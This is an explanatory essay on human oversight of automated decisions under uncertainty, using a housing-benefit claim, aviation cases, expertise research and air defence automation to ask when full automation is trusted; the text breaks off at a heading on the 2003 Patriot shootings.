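# Human oversight of automated decisions under uncertainty: when full automation is trusted, and what education can do

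## What do human oversight and uncertainty mean?

Human oversight of automated decisions means that at least one person monitors an automated system, judges its decisions and can intervene. An automated decision is one that a machine makes, or in practice settles, using fixed rules or a model learned from data. Such decisions now help determine who receives social benefits or credit, whom an employer recruits and what diagnosis a patient gets, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how European Union institutions handle personal data. Legislators often require oversight as a safeguard, but researchers disagree about how much it achieves, partly because people use the same words in different senses.

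A benefits claim can illustrate these terms. Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit and declares an income of 900 euros a month, but the tax office's record shows 1,400. She may have left out a second job, her employer may have paid several months of overtime at once, or a clerk may have typed another person's number into her file. The agency could organise the decision in at least three ways.

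In the first, the machine compares the two figures and recommends a refusal, but an officer decides and can phone the employer first. In the second, the machine schedules the refusal and the officer has two days to veto it; if he does nothing, the letter goes out. In the third, the machine refuses the claim and sends the letter, and no official looks at the file unless the woman complains.

The first arrangement may only look like a human decision. The EDPS argues that if the officer accepts the refusal mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

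### Ten levels of automation

Engineers place such arrangements on a ten-step scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers this scale as a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The steps fall into five groups.

| Levels | What the machine does | In the benefits claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer finds and compares the records himself |
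| 2–4 | Offers all the options (2), a few (3) or a single suggestion (4) | The machine recommends refusal and the officer decides |
| 5–6 | Acts if the person approves (5), or unless the person vetoes in time (6) | The refusal waits for a click, or for two days of silence |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or when it decides to (9) | The letter goes out and the officer may hear of it |
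| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The letter goes out and no officer has any part in it |

From level 7 upward, nobody approves each case or has a set period to stop it. This is full automation, even if an officer receives a notice of every refusal.

Parasuraman and his co-authors split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting, and a designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage. The benefits agency might let the machine fetch both income records unaided, leave the officer to work out why they differ and what to do, and then have the machine send the letter. The level set for gathering information can matter as much as the level set for choosing. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people find automation at different stages of a judge's work, defines low automation of information gathering as a computer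 that collects and displays material and offers filters. Under full automation of that stage, the computer collects, filters and ranks the material but displays none of it, so an officer who kept the final choice would have to make it without seeing the material.

The scale has its critics. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, an engineer's essay on dividing work between people and computers, defends it as a shared language for designers but concedes that it mainly describes who holds authority, and much less how the two work together. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex plants, agree with their colleague Kaber that predictions from models of this kind often fail to match what operators do. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to putting automation and human control on a single line. He treats them as two dimensions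 and wants designs that are high on both. Such a benefits system might settle every routine claim unaided and still let the officer read the reasons, halt a batch of letters and reverse any refusal. A level on the scale therefore shows the order of events and who holds the veto, but not whether that person can use it well.

### What effective oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as supervision by one or more people, who usually also have the authority to change how the system runs or what results from it. This includes intervening while the system runs, reversing a faulty decision afterwards and adjusting the settings for later ones. The EDPS adopts this definition and adds that oversight is *meaningful* when it improves decisions and is more than a formality, and *effective* when it has a tangible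 good effect on outcomes. Sterz and colleagues treat the two adjectives as synonyms, but an officer's signature alone meets neither standard.

Their conditions follow from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly to reduce possible harm, or "risk" in its everyday sense. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it, if they know that the harm is coming and which action would help, if they can carry out that action, and if they want to. The four conditions are therefore causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. In the benefits office, any one of these can fail while the others hold.

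Oversight first requires the power to change a decision. The officer may see at once that the tax record belongs to somebody else but have no way to stop the refusal. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence the system, and a veto button whose messages nobody processes would be one. Something similar happened in the United Kingdom in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

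If the officer has a working veto but sees only a refusal code, without the two income figures, he cannot tell overtime from a second job. He needs only enough knowledge to pick the right action, but this can include social knowledge that isn't in any file, such as that seasonal workers in the district receive their wages in lump sums.

Even an overseer who has the veto and the figures can lose self-control through fatigue, for example on the three-hundredth file of the day. Boredom can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues describe a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention wanders. Acting fast does not in itself remove self-control, since a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot would injure someone, is still in control of what they do.

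Intentions are the least visible of the four. If the officer's manager rates him by the number of claims he closes, he may let stand a refusal he believes is wrong. Having to justify each veto in writing can have the same effect, although it makes other people more careful, so Sterz and colleagues list accountability as both a help and a hindrance. Prejudice is also a matter of intentions, since a hostile officer can use real power and good information to do harm.

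The first three conditions together make up what Sterz and colleagues mean by moral responsibility. An officer without a working veto is therefore not responsible for the wrongful refusal, regardless of his job description, and we have to look for whoever had the power, such as the agency that installed the system. The account's weak point is the word "sufficient" in its definitions of power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional, because a factory robot may need a stop button while an admissions committee may need only the freedom to disregard a recommendation. They leave open how much is enough in a given setting, and they admit that in some cases only empirical research can settle which design features support which condition. The four conditions are therefore more useful for finding what an arrangement lacks than for certifying that it works.

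### Risk, uncertainty and the use of more data

Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet in the benefits claim, because the facts are unclear. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A business in that position cannot foresee how a single venture will end, but over many ventures it can turn its losses into a fixed cost. Likewise, an agency that knew that payroll errors caused three in every hundred mismatches could not tell whether one had caused this woman's, but it could work out how many wrongful refusals a strict rule would cause and decide whether to accept them.

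Under uncertainty, it has no such number, or no reliable one. Perhaps nobody has counted payroll errors, or the true explanation is one that nobody has listed. Even when a number exists, it depends on how cases are grouped. Knight observed that people predict the future from the past by assuming that things of the same kind behave in the same way, and that they have to group things differently for different purposes. The woman's claim could be grouped with those of part-time workers, first-time applicants, or people whose employer has just changed its payroll software. Each group may have its own error rate, and the rates don't show which group is the right one.

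In ordinary speech "uncertainty" covers several further troubles, and they call for different remedies.

*Chance* is the randomness of events themselves. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) uses the usual technical terms, "aleatoric uncertainty" for inherent randomness and "epistemic uncertainty" for lack of knowledge. Whether the woman's employer will offer her extra shifts next month is partly chance. More past cases would help the agency estimate the probability, but the outcome would remain uncertain. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on the calibration of classifiers, additional cases reduce epistemic uncertainty, while additional useful facts per case reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average. In a single case, a new fact can increase aleatoric uncertainty. For example, learning that a flat is a Park Avenue penthouse may move the probability of a sale closer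 to one half.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or *missing information* therefore depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), warn against treating the two as absolute notions. A sudden jump in income is noise to a model that receives only monthly totals, but if the model can read payslips, the jump reflects missing information that a document would supply. The right payslip might settle this woman's case.

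A million other people's payslips might not reduce an agency's uncertainty about a self-employed person's claim. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this can happen with a simple example. All past cases come from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips unrelated to a hidden yes-or-no fact. The case to decide is in a second region, where that fact alone determines the outcome. The learner's uncertainty about this case stays at one bit, the same as for a fair coin, however many cases it collects from the first region, but a single observation from the second reduces it to zero. If a share η of the data comes from the second region, *n* cases hardly reduce the uncertainty unless η is at least about 1/*n*. An agency with one self-employed claimant in every ten thousand files would therefore need on the order of ten thousand files before they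 began to help with a self-employed claim.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove. The proof shows that the third kind exists, but it cannot show how common it is in a real benefits office. Any agency whose files come mostly from one type of claimant has reason to worry about it.

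*Unreliable sensors* raise a similar difficulty because they supply plenty of data, but the data are wrong. On Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, ice caused the air pressure instruments to give the pilots false information, and Cummings judged that the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope. The benefits agency's sensor is its payroll feed. If an employer's software reports every payment twice, another year of reports repeats the mistake. A second source or a check against a known value helps. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares the outlooks of physicists and machine learning researchers, likewise recommends new kinds of experiment or calibration measurements for systematic errors.

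*Unforeseen situations* are those the designers did not anticipate. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS attributes the failure to lighting and obstacles that were rare in the training data. A similar case in welfare is a claimant whose hardship is undocumented. Wider data collection makes such situations less common but cannot eliminate them, because people only collect data on situations they think to look for.

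That leaves *disagreement about what a good outcome is*. Suppose the extra income turns out to be a single overtime payment, and the rules leave the officer discretion. One officer cares most about overpayment and another about eviction. Figures on evictions may sway them, but no amount of data can settle how much an eviction should weigh against a sum of public money. Clearer instructions can reduce some disagreement. Baan and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) that variation among the people who label data can be reducible where the guidelines influence it, though researchers usually classify it as irreducible. A benefits manual could narrow the gap between the two officers in the same way, but someone with the authority to do so would first have to make the choice of values for them.

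### Trust and reliance

Trust is the officer's attitude to a machine whose recommendation he cannot fully check, and reliance is what he does with that recommendation. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, treat trust as one influence on whether people use automation, alongside mental workload and risk, and find that large differences between individuals make use hard to predict. They call over-reliance "misuse". Reliance does not always follow trust. An officer who doubts the machine may let its refusals through because three hundred files are waiting, and a colleague who trusts it may read every payslip because the manual requires it. Asking officers how far they trust the system is therefore a poor way to find out what they do with its advice.

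Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The officer shows it when he refuses the claim without opening the payslip in the file, and when he approves a self-contradictory claim because no warning appeared on his screen.

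## Which tasks can be left to a machine?

A designer who sets the level of automation for each stage of a job needs a way to tell which tasks suit a machine. The best-known attempt to provide one is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), in which ten psychologists planned research for the future American air traffic control system. They listed six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines seemed to surpass people.

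| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
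| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of these entries were based on measurements. In one experiment, disoriented pilots who were suddenly shown their instrument panel took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have reacted much faster. The group admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build later.

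Under the list, the machine at the benefits office would compare the two income figures and the officer would phone the employer. Fitts and colleagues argued against having the machine do the work while a person watches. People become bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and someone who must take over in an emergency needs to know what was happening just before it. The group preferred to give people active work and have machines check them, for example with equipment that prevents a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

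Fifty years later, Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected the whole method in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (The acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Designers who use such lists assume they can swap a person for a machine and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Dekker and Woods hold that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. If a machine settles the simple claims, for instance, the officer spends his day on disputed ones and may lose his sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. Dekker and Woods would therefore ask how to make people and automation work well together, instead of who does what.

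Their objection is a good reason to look at the whole job before automating part of it. But the agency still has to decide whether the machine may send the letter, and asking how people and machines work together doesn't settle that. Cummings accepts that such lists can give engineers a mistaken justification for replacing people, but she thinks designers need some criteria, and hers start from the way a person does a task.

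### Skills, rules and knowledge

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three kinds of human performance by how a person controls what they are doing.

*Skill-based behaviour* runs without conscious control once the person has formed an intention. A cyclist doesn't decide how far to lean and couldn't explain it afterwards. Rasmussen thought that only slow, very accurate movements, such as drawing, rely on constantly correcting small errors. The senses are too slow to correct a rapid sequence, so the body acts on an internal model of what is about to happen and uses the senses to keep that model up to date.

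In *rule-based behaviour*, a person follows a stored procedure. They may have learned it from experience or from a colleague, and can usually state it. They often don't think about the goal, because a familiar sign triggers the procedure directly. For example, an officer sees a certain refusal code and reaches for a certain form.

*Knowledge-based behaviour* begins when the situation is unfamiliar and no rule fits. The person has to state the goal, think of possible plans and test them by trying them out or by working through them in a mental model of the system.

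Moving from rules to knowledge can be hard. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators kept looking for a rule when they needed to work out what the plant was doing. In testimony to Congress that Rasmussen cites, one operator said that the instruments suited only the accidents the designers had anticipated, and that he had drawn the wrong conclusion from a high reading because he interpreted it according to the emergency procedure. Another said that the crew were still trying to determine which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

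Which of the three kinds a task falls under depends on the person and the situation. A new officer may have to reason through a payroll mismatch that a colleague with ten years' experience settles by rule. Rasmussen says the boundary between skill and rule depends on training and attention.

### Expertise and uncertainty

In 2014, Cummings extended this scheme by adding *expertise* as a fourth kind of behaviour, above knowledge-based behaviour. She also made uncertainty the vertical axis of her diagram, so that the higher kinds of behaviour go with more uncertain situations. The uncertainty may come from outside the system, as when birds fly near an airport, or from inside it, as when a sensor fails or an operator behaves unpredictably. She presents the four kinds as a continuum without sharp thresholds, and flying includes examples of all four.

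Holding an aircraft at a given altitude, heading and speed is skill-based. Student pilots spend much of their training learning to scan the instruments, notice a deviation and correct it. An autopilot easily outperforms pilots at this because it doesn't share two human limitations. People struggle to stay focused for more than 20 or 30 minutes, and they need about half a second to turn a perception into a movement.

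When an engine warning light comes on, the pilot's behaviour becomes rule-based. The pilot can't memorise every procedure, so he or she looks up the right one in a manual and follows the steps. A computer would carry out the steps more consistently. Choosing the procedure is the difficult part, because the same audible alert can indicate different failures and several systems may fail at once.

In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds over New York. No procedure settled whether the captain should try for a nearby airport or ditch in the Hudson River. Cummings treats the captain's decision as knowledge-based. He used what he knew of the aircraft and its surroundings to run a quick mental simulation. The captain chose the river, and everyone on board survived.

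The pilot chose where to land, but the aircraft's computers did much of the skill-based work that made the landing possible. With both engines out, the Airbus A320's flight control system trims the plane, calculates the ideal glide speed and adjusts the pitch, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand. Cummings also mentions a button that seals the aircraft before it enters the water, although according to the accident investigators, the crew never pressed it.

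Expertise is the ability to use knowledge under widely different and uncertain conditions. Repetition can make a person knowledgeable, but expertise requires varied and uncertain experience. Cummings compares two pilots who have flown the same number of hours, in the thousands. The one who has had to respond to many system failures is more of an expert than the one who has had none.

Her advice on automation follows the same order.

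| Kind of behaviour | Example in flight | What Cummings recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Holding altitude | Best candidate for automation, if sensors reliably report the state of the system and any error |
| Rule-based | Choosing and following the procedure for an engine warning | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge-based | Deciding to ditch flight 1549 | A computer can organise, filter and combine the data |
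| Expertise | Judgement gained from many different failures | Human reasoning is superior, with automation as a teammate |

The condition about sensors matters at every level, because a computer can only correct an error that it detects. Aircraft have been able to land themselves for years because they measure their motion very precisely. Cummings contrasts them with surgical robots, which in 2014 lacked the reliable sensors they would need to work without a surgeon guiding the instruments. A driverless car of that time might park itself but fail to interpret a police officer's gestures. The same condition applies to rule-based tasks, since a route planner can find the fastest route only if it has information about accidents blocking the roads.

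Her account of skill explains less about driving than Rasmussen's does. She quotes his description of a person responding to an error signal, the gap between the actual and the intended state, as though it covered skill-based behaviour in general, but Rasmussen meant it to cover only occasional cases. Keeping an aircraft level fits the description well. A driver in a busy street, however, needs to anticipate what a child on the pavement will do, and no instrument shows the gap between where the child is and where the child intends to be. If Rasmussen is right that most skill depends on a model of what will happen next, automating it requires good sensors, but they may not be enough.

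Cummings used the scheme again in *Informing Autonomous System Design* (2018), presenting it as a way for people from different technical backgrounds to think about dividing tasks with autonomous systems. At a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she said that tasks at the lower end of the scheme could be fully automated, with people called in only when a problem arises, but that people must be in the loop wherever uncertainty is likely. Her evidence that machine perception is weak included a computer vision system that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign.

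Organisations must consider more than uncertainty when deciding whether to automate a task. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on when a machine should do a task alone, when it should advise a person and when the two should work together. Automation is more suitable when a task is routine or must be repeated more often than staff could manage. It is less suitable when a task is complex, the stakes are high, experts have never written down the knowledge required or workers need to maintain their skills. These considerations often conflict. For example, a million benefit claims a year may be too many for officers to read, but a wrongful refusal can cause a family to lose its home.

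### Do experts do best where uncertainty is highest?

When Cummings calls human reasoning superior at the top of her diagram, she means superior to a machine's. According to the research that Irons and colleagues reviewed, uncertainty makes decisions slower and less accurate for both people and machines, so the case for a person must be that human performance suffers less.

Flight 1549 is only one success, so it isn't enough to establish this. The pilots of Air France 447 also faced great uncertainty, and they crashed. Cummings may be right to blame a lack of expertise, but her explanation would be impossible to refute if people counted as experts only when things went well. Her definition avoids this circular reasoning, because we could count the failures a pilot had dealt with before the emergency. She doesn't cite a study that has done this count and compared the results.

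Psychologists have studied the question more directly, and for a long time they seemed to disagree. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to find out why. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, while Kahneman's experiments mostly showed intuition failing.

Klein and his colleagues began by studying commanders of firefighting crews. They expected the commanders to compare two options under pressure, but the commanders usually considered only one. Over more than a decade of experience, the commanders had learned to recognise patterns that brought a plausible action to mind. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem and moved to another option only if they could not fix the first. In another study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognise infants with life-threatening infections before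 the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Careful interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman's experience was different. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

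Kahneman and Klein agree that these results are compatible, because intuition is trustworthy only under two conditions. Some signs in the environment must reliably go with some outcomes, and the person must have had an opportunity to learn these regularities through practice and feedback. A person's confidence does not indicate whether either condition holds.

The nurses met both conditions. Infected infants show recurring signs, and the nurse soon learns from a blood test whether she was right. A benefits officer who judges which claimants are dishonest gets much less feedback, because he hears about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals. Twenty years in the job could make him very confident without making him more accurate.

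Cummings's claim therefore needs qualifying, because experience of uncertainty doesn't produce expertise by itself. Kahneman's experience of choosing officers didn't make him good at it. The pilot in her example learns from many failures because an aircraft follows stable physical laws and responds at once to what the pilot does. Even on flight 1549, part of the task was familiar. Few airline captains have lost both engines at low altitude, but every captain has spent years judging how far an aircraft will travel as it descends.

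An environment can be both uncertain and regular. A poker player never knows the next card, but good players win over many hands because the probabilities are stable and the results arrive quickly. Expertise depends on whether a person can learn something from past cases that will hold in the next one.

Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by the judgement of their peers, because performance in fires and battles is rarely measured objectively. Peer judgement can separate a good commander from a mediocre one, but it cannot show that the good commander would outperform a formula. That comparison comes from the research that first made Kahneman sceptical.

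### Formulas, broken legs and simple rules

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success in education, reoffending and violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians discussed the individual at length and neglected the base rate, which is how common the outcome was among similar people.

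Another reason is inconsistency. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Lewis Goldberg demonstrated the cost of this in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who had to decide from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The material covered 861 patients, and the test had 11 scales. For each clinician Goldberg estimated the weights that best reproduced that clinician's own judgements:

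*predicted judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁*

Here each *x* is a patient's score on one scale and each *b* is the weight the clinician seemed to give it. Goldberg then tested the clinicians and their models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Such a model contains only the clinician's knowledge, so its advantage must come from applying that knowledge the same way every time.

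These forecasts were highly uncertain, yet the experts did worse. That is a serious problem for any rule that assigns uncertain decisions to people. In such cases, most of the uncertainty comes from chance or from facts that nobody has, and a person who tries to explain every detail of a case adds errors.

Meehl himself described the kind of case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and it has usually been right about him. We then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare, but anyone can see that he will stay at home.

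The broken-leg example is persuasive because the fact is easy to verify, its effect is obvious and the formula omits it. A tax record that belongs to another person has all three features, so the officer should overrule the machine, but an impression that the claimant sounded evasive has none of them. Meehl later argued, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many. The example therefore justifies giving people a veto only if they can tell real exceptions from cases that merely feel special.

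Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies simple decision rules, draws a different lesson from uncertainty. He argues that when conditions are unstable and data are scarce, a simple rule can predict better than a complex model. The reason is statistical. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

*expected error = bias² + variance + noise*

Bias is error that occurs because the model is too simple or otherwise wrong on average. Variance is error that occurs because a different sample of past cases would have produced a different model. Noise is error that no model can remove. A complex model usually has less bias, but it has more variance because it has more quantities to estimate. If the sample is small, the increase in variance can be larger than the reduction in bias.

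One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples comes from investment. To spread money over 50 assets in the theoretically best way, an investor has to estimate 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances. The simple alternative, putting an equal amount into each asset, requires no estimates. In 2009 the economists DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal division with 14 more elaborate models, and none of them was consistently better on new data. They calculated that, for 50 assets, the standard optimising model would need about 500 years of monthly data to beat equal division, and markets are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

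Drawing on Gigerenzer's work, Cummings writes that judgement and intuition let experts assess a situation quickly, without comparing every possible plan. She also notes that optimising algorithms consider only the variables that designers thought of and could quantify, so a good enough solution may be better than one that is optimal on false assumptions. Both points count against complicated models, but they don't show that a person has to apply the simple rule, since a computer can also divide money equally among 50 assets. Gigerenzer's argument is therefore a reason for an agency to choose its model carefully, but it leaves open whether a person or a machine should use that model.

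### How the scheme has fared since 2014

In 2014 Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially true expertise, was "for now" outside the realm of computers, and she expected slow progress. She thought IBM's Watson, a quiz-playing system that many people admired at the time, searched large databases and produced formulaic answers. She also cited a system that learned to recognise images without labels but was only 15.8 percent accurate.

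That judgement has not lasted. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems are new each year, and no known procedure solves them, so a contestant has to form a plan and test it. This fits Rasmussen's description of knowledge-based behaviour, at least if we judge by the task rather than by what happens inside the system. Both systems failed on the same problem, which required an ingenious arrangement of rectangular tiles.

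Research has also changed. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose computer programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models then build on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. AI has advanced since then, and by late 2026 machines can reason about at least some unfamiliar problems.

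It matters, though, that people or programs could check these results. AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which people can write an automatic test. With such a test, even an unreliable system can be very useful. Suppose a program finds a valid proof in 5 percent of its attempts and a checker rejects every invalid one. In 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The captain of flight 1549, by contrast, had only one attempt, and nobody could have checked his decision before he landed.

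Long tasks without such a check require a more reliable system. If a system gets each step right 99 times in 100 and the errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and measured how often AI systems completed the same tasks. The best system they tested had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that took people about an hour, but it reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Newer systems manage much longer tasks, but an 80 percent success rate would still be far too low for an autopilot.

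The same researchers rated how "messy" the tasks were, for example whether the environment changed during the work or the goal was unclear. Systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate as on the others, which is evidence of a lag rather than a permanent limit.

The order of Cummings's four kinds has been a poor guide to what machines master first. It implies that they should master skills first and knowledge much later, yet computers beat the world's best chess players long before they could drive through a city, which millions of people do every day. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already observed in the 1980s that it was easier to give computers adult performance on intelligence tests than the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo's cars rely on laser scanners, radar and detailed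 maps, which give them much better information than the vision systems that worried Cummings.

The uncertainty axis explains these cases better. Chess and mathematics demand a great deal of knowledge, but the rules are fixed and the whole problem is visible. Cummings herself described both chess and Watson's task as low in uncertainty. Handling a city street takes skills that most adults have, but many things happen there that nobody has specified in advance. These examples show that a task can require difficult thinking without much uncertainty, or the reverse, although Cummings drew the two as increasing together.

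But the axis also needs correcting, because it treats all uncertainty alike. Meehl's evidence favours a formula over an expert when chance dominates and there are plenty of similar cases. When the sensors are wrong, a person helps only if they have another source of information. People have the clearest advantage when they can find out something relevant that is missing from the machine's data, as with the broken leg.

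Kahneman and Klein's conditions, regularities and feedback, apply to learned models too, so a machine can often learn to match experts in the settings where they acquire good intuition. Neonatal infection is an example, since the signs recur and blood tests can label thousands of past cases. Expert nurses may stay ahead there as long as nobody records the signs they notice, but once they have described those signs, programmers can use them too.

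In the benefits office, the machine can therefore compare the income figures and can probably approve claims in which every record agrees, provided that someone regularly checks a sample. Claims with a mismatch are better left to the officer. He may be no better than the machine at guessing from the file whether 1,400 euros means a second job or late overtime, but he can phone the employer and ask.

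## Why are the most automated systems often used in the most uncertain conditions?

In wartime, the crew of an air defence system, which detects, tracks and destroys aircraft and missiles, may not know what an approaching object is or whose it is. They can't put off the decision while they find out, as an officer unsure about a benefit claim can by phoning the employer. Cummings's scheme would leave such an uncertain decision to a person. Yet armies have automated much of air defence, and at least one government has let a computer settle welfare cases in which the decisive facts were missing.

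Organisations use highly automated systems in uncertain conditions for five reasons: people have too little time to act, there are too many cases, communications are lost, staff are expensive, or designers mistake an uncertain matter for a settled rule. These reasons explain particular systems well, but it is harder to show that the pattern is common, because machines that work in stable conditions are rarely investigated.

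### From control to supervision in air defence

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems that at least 60 countries have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, which protect a ship or base against targets within about 15 kilometres. Another eleven defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. Where they could find the figures, Bode and Watts recorded how quickly each system can engage a target after detecting it and how many targets it can handle at once. They also traced each system's upgrades.

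They found that armies and manufacturers had added automation in small steps, and that operators had moved from active control to supervision. A naval gunner in the Second World War kept an enemy aircraft in his sights by hand, while the gunsight corrected for how far the plane would move before the shell arrived. The operator of a modern close-in weapon in automatic mode watches the system select and engage targets, and can stop it.

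Most of these systems also have a manual mode, in which the operator must authorise any launch. Manual mode is level 5 or lower on the ten-step scale, while automatic mode is usually level 6, just short of full automation. Bode and Watts argue that the two modes can become indistinguishable at high speed, since an approval that must come within seconds works much like a veto. Five of the close-in weapons in their catalogue reportedly respond in about six seconds. In that time an operator can press a stop button but can hardly find out what the object is, so he has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power but not enough knowledge to use it.

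The catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts call its entries indicative rather than definite. A company may exaggerate how fast its product is, and armies keep their rules of engagement secret. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of what the systems can do but much weaker evidence of how often crews switch them to automatic.

### Time, numbers and lost communications

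Navies turned to close-in weapons because attacks had become faster. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles, and naval planners concluded that their defences reacted too slowly. The American Phalanx gun, which can track and fire automatically, entered service in 1980. If a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away travelling at 900 metres a second, the missile will arrive in less than 17 seconds. The gun needs some of that time to aim and fire, so the crew has little time to discuss the decision.

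The number of targets can overwhelm a crew even when each one arrives slowly enough for them to consider it. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once, and an operator who spent ten seconds on each would need six minutes. In *Patriot Wars*, an account of more than 35 years' work with the US Army's Patriot air defence system, Hawley (2017) severely criticises the system's automation but accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles requires it, because operators could not keep up if they controlled each engagement themselves.

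A crew that cannot reach anyone else has to decide using only what its own equipment shows. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Tor-M1 systems are mounted on vehicles and usually have no connection to the national radar network. According to the Iranian commander whose account Bode and Watts report, the unit had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. Its operator asked for permission to fire, but the request did not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic, and he had about ten seconds to decide.

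This disaster is limited evidence about automation because nobody outside Iran knows which mode the system was in. The official explanation is that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think this suggests the system was in manual mode, because the two fly so differently that the software would not have confused them. If it was, the lost connection left one badly informed person to make the decision.

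A long signal delay can also rule out human control. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, a radio signal took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth, but the descent lasted only about seven, so the spacecraft had to land itself. During the descent, its computer compared camera images with a map that engineers had made from orbital images, and chose a safe spot within reach. The fully automated landing worked in a place nobody had visited, partly because the engineers had spent years reducing the uncertainty.

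### The Patriot shootings of 2003

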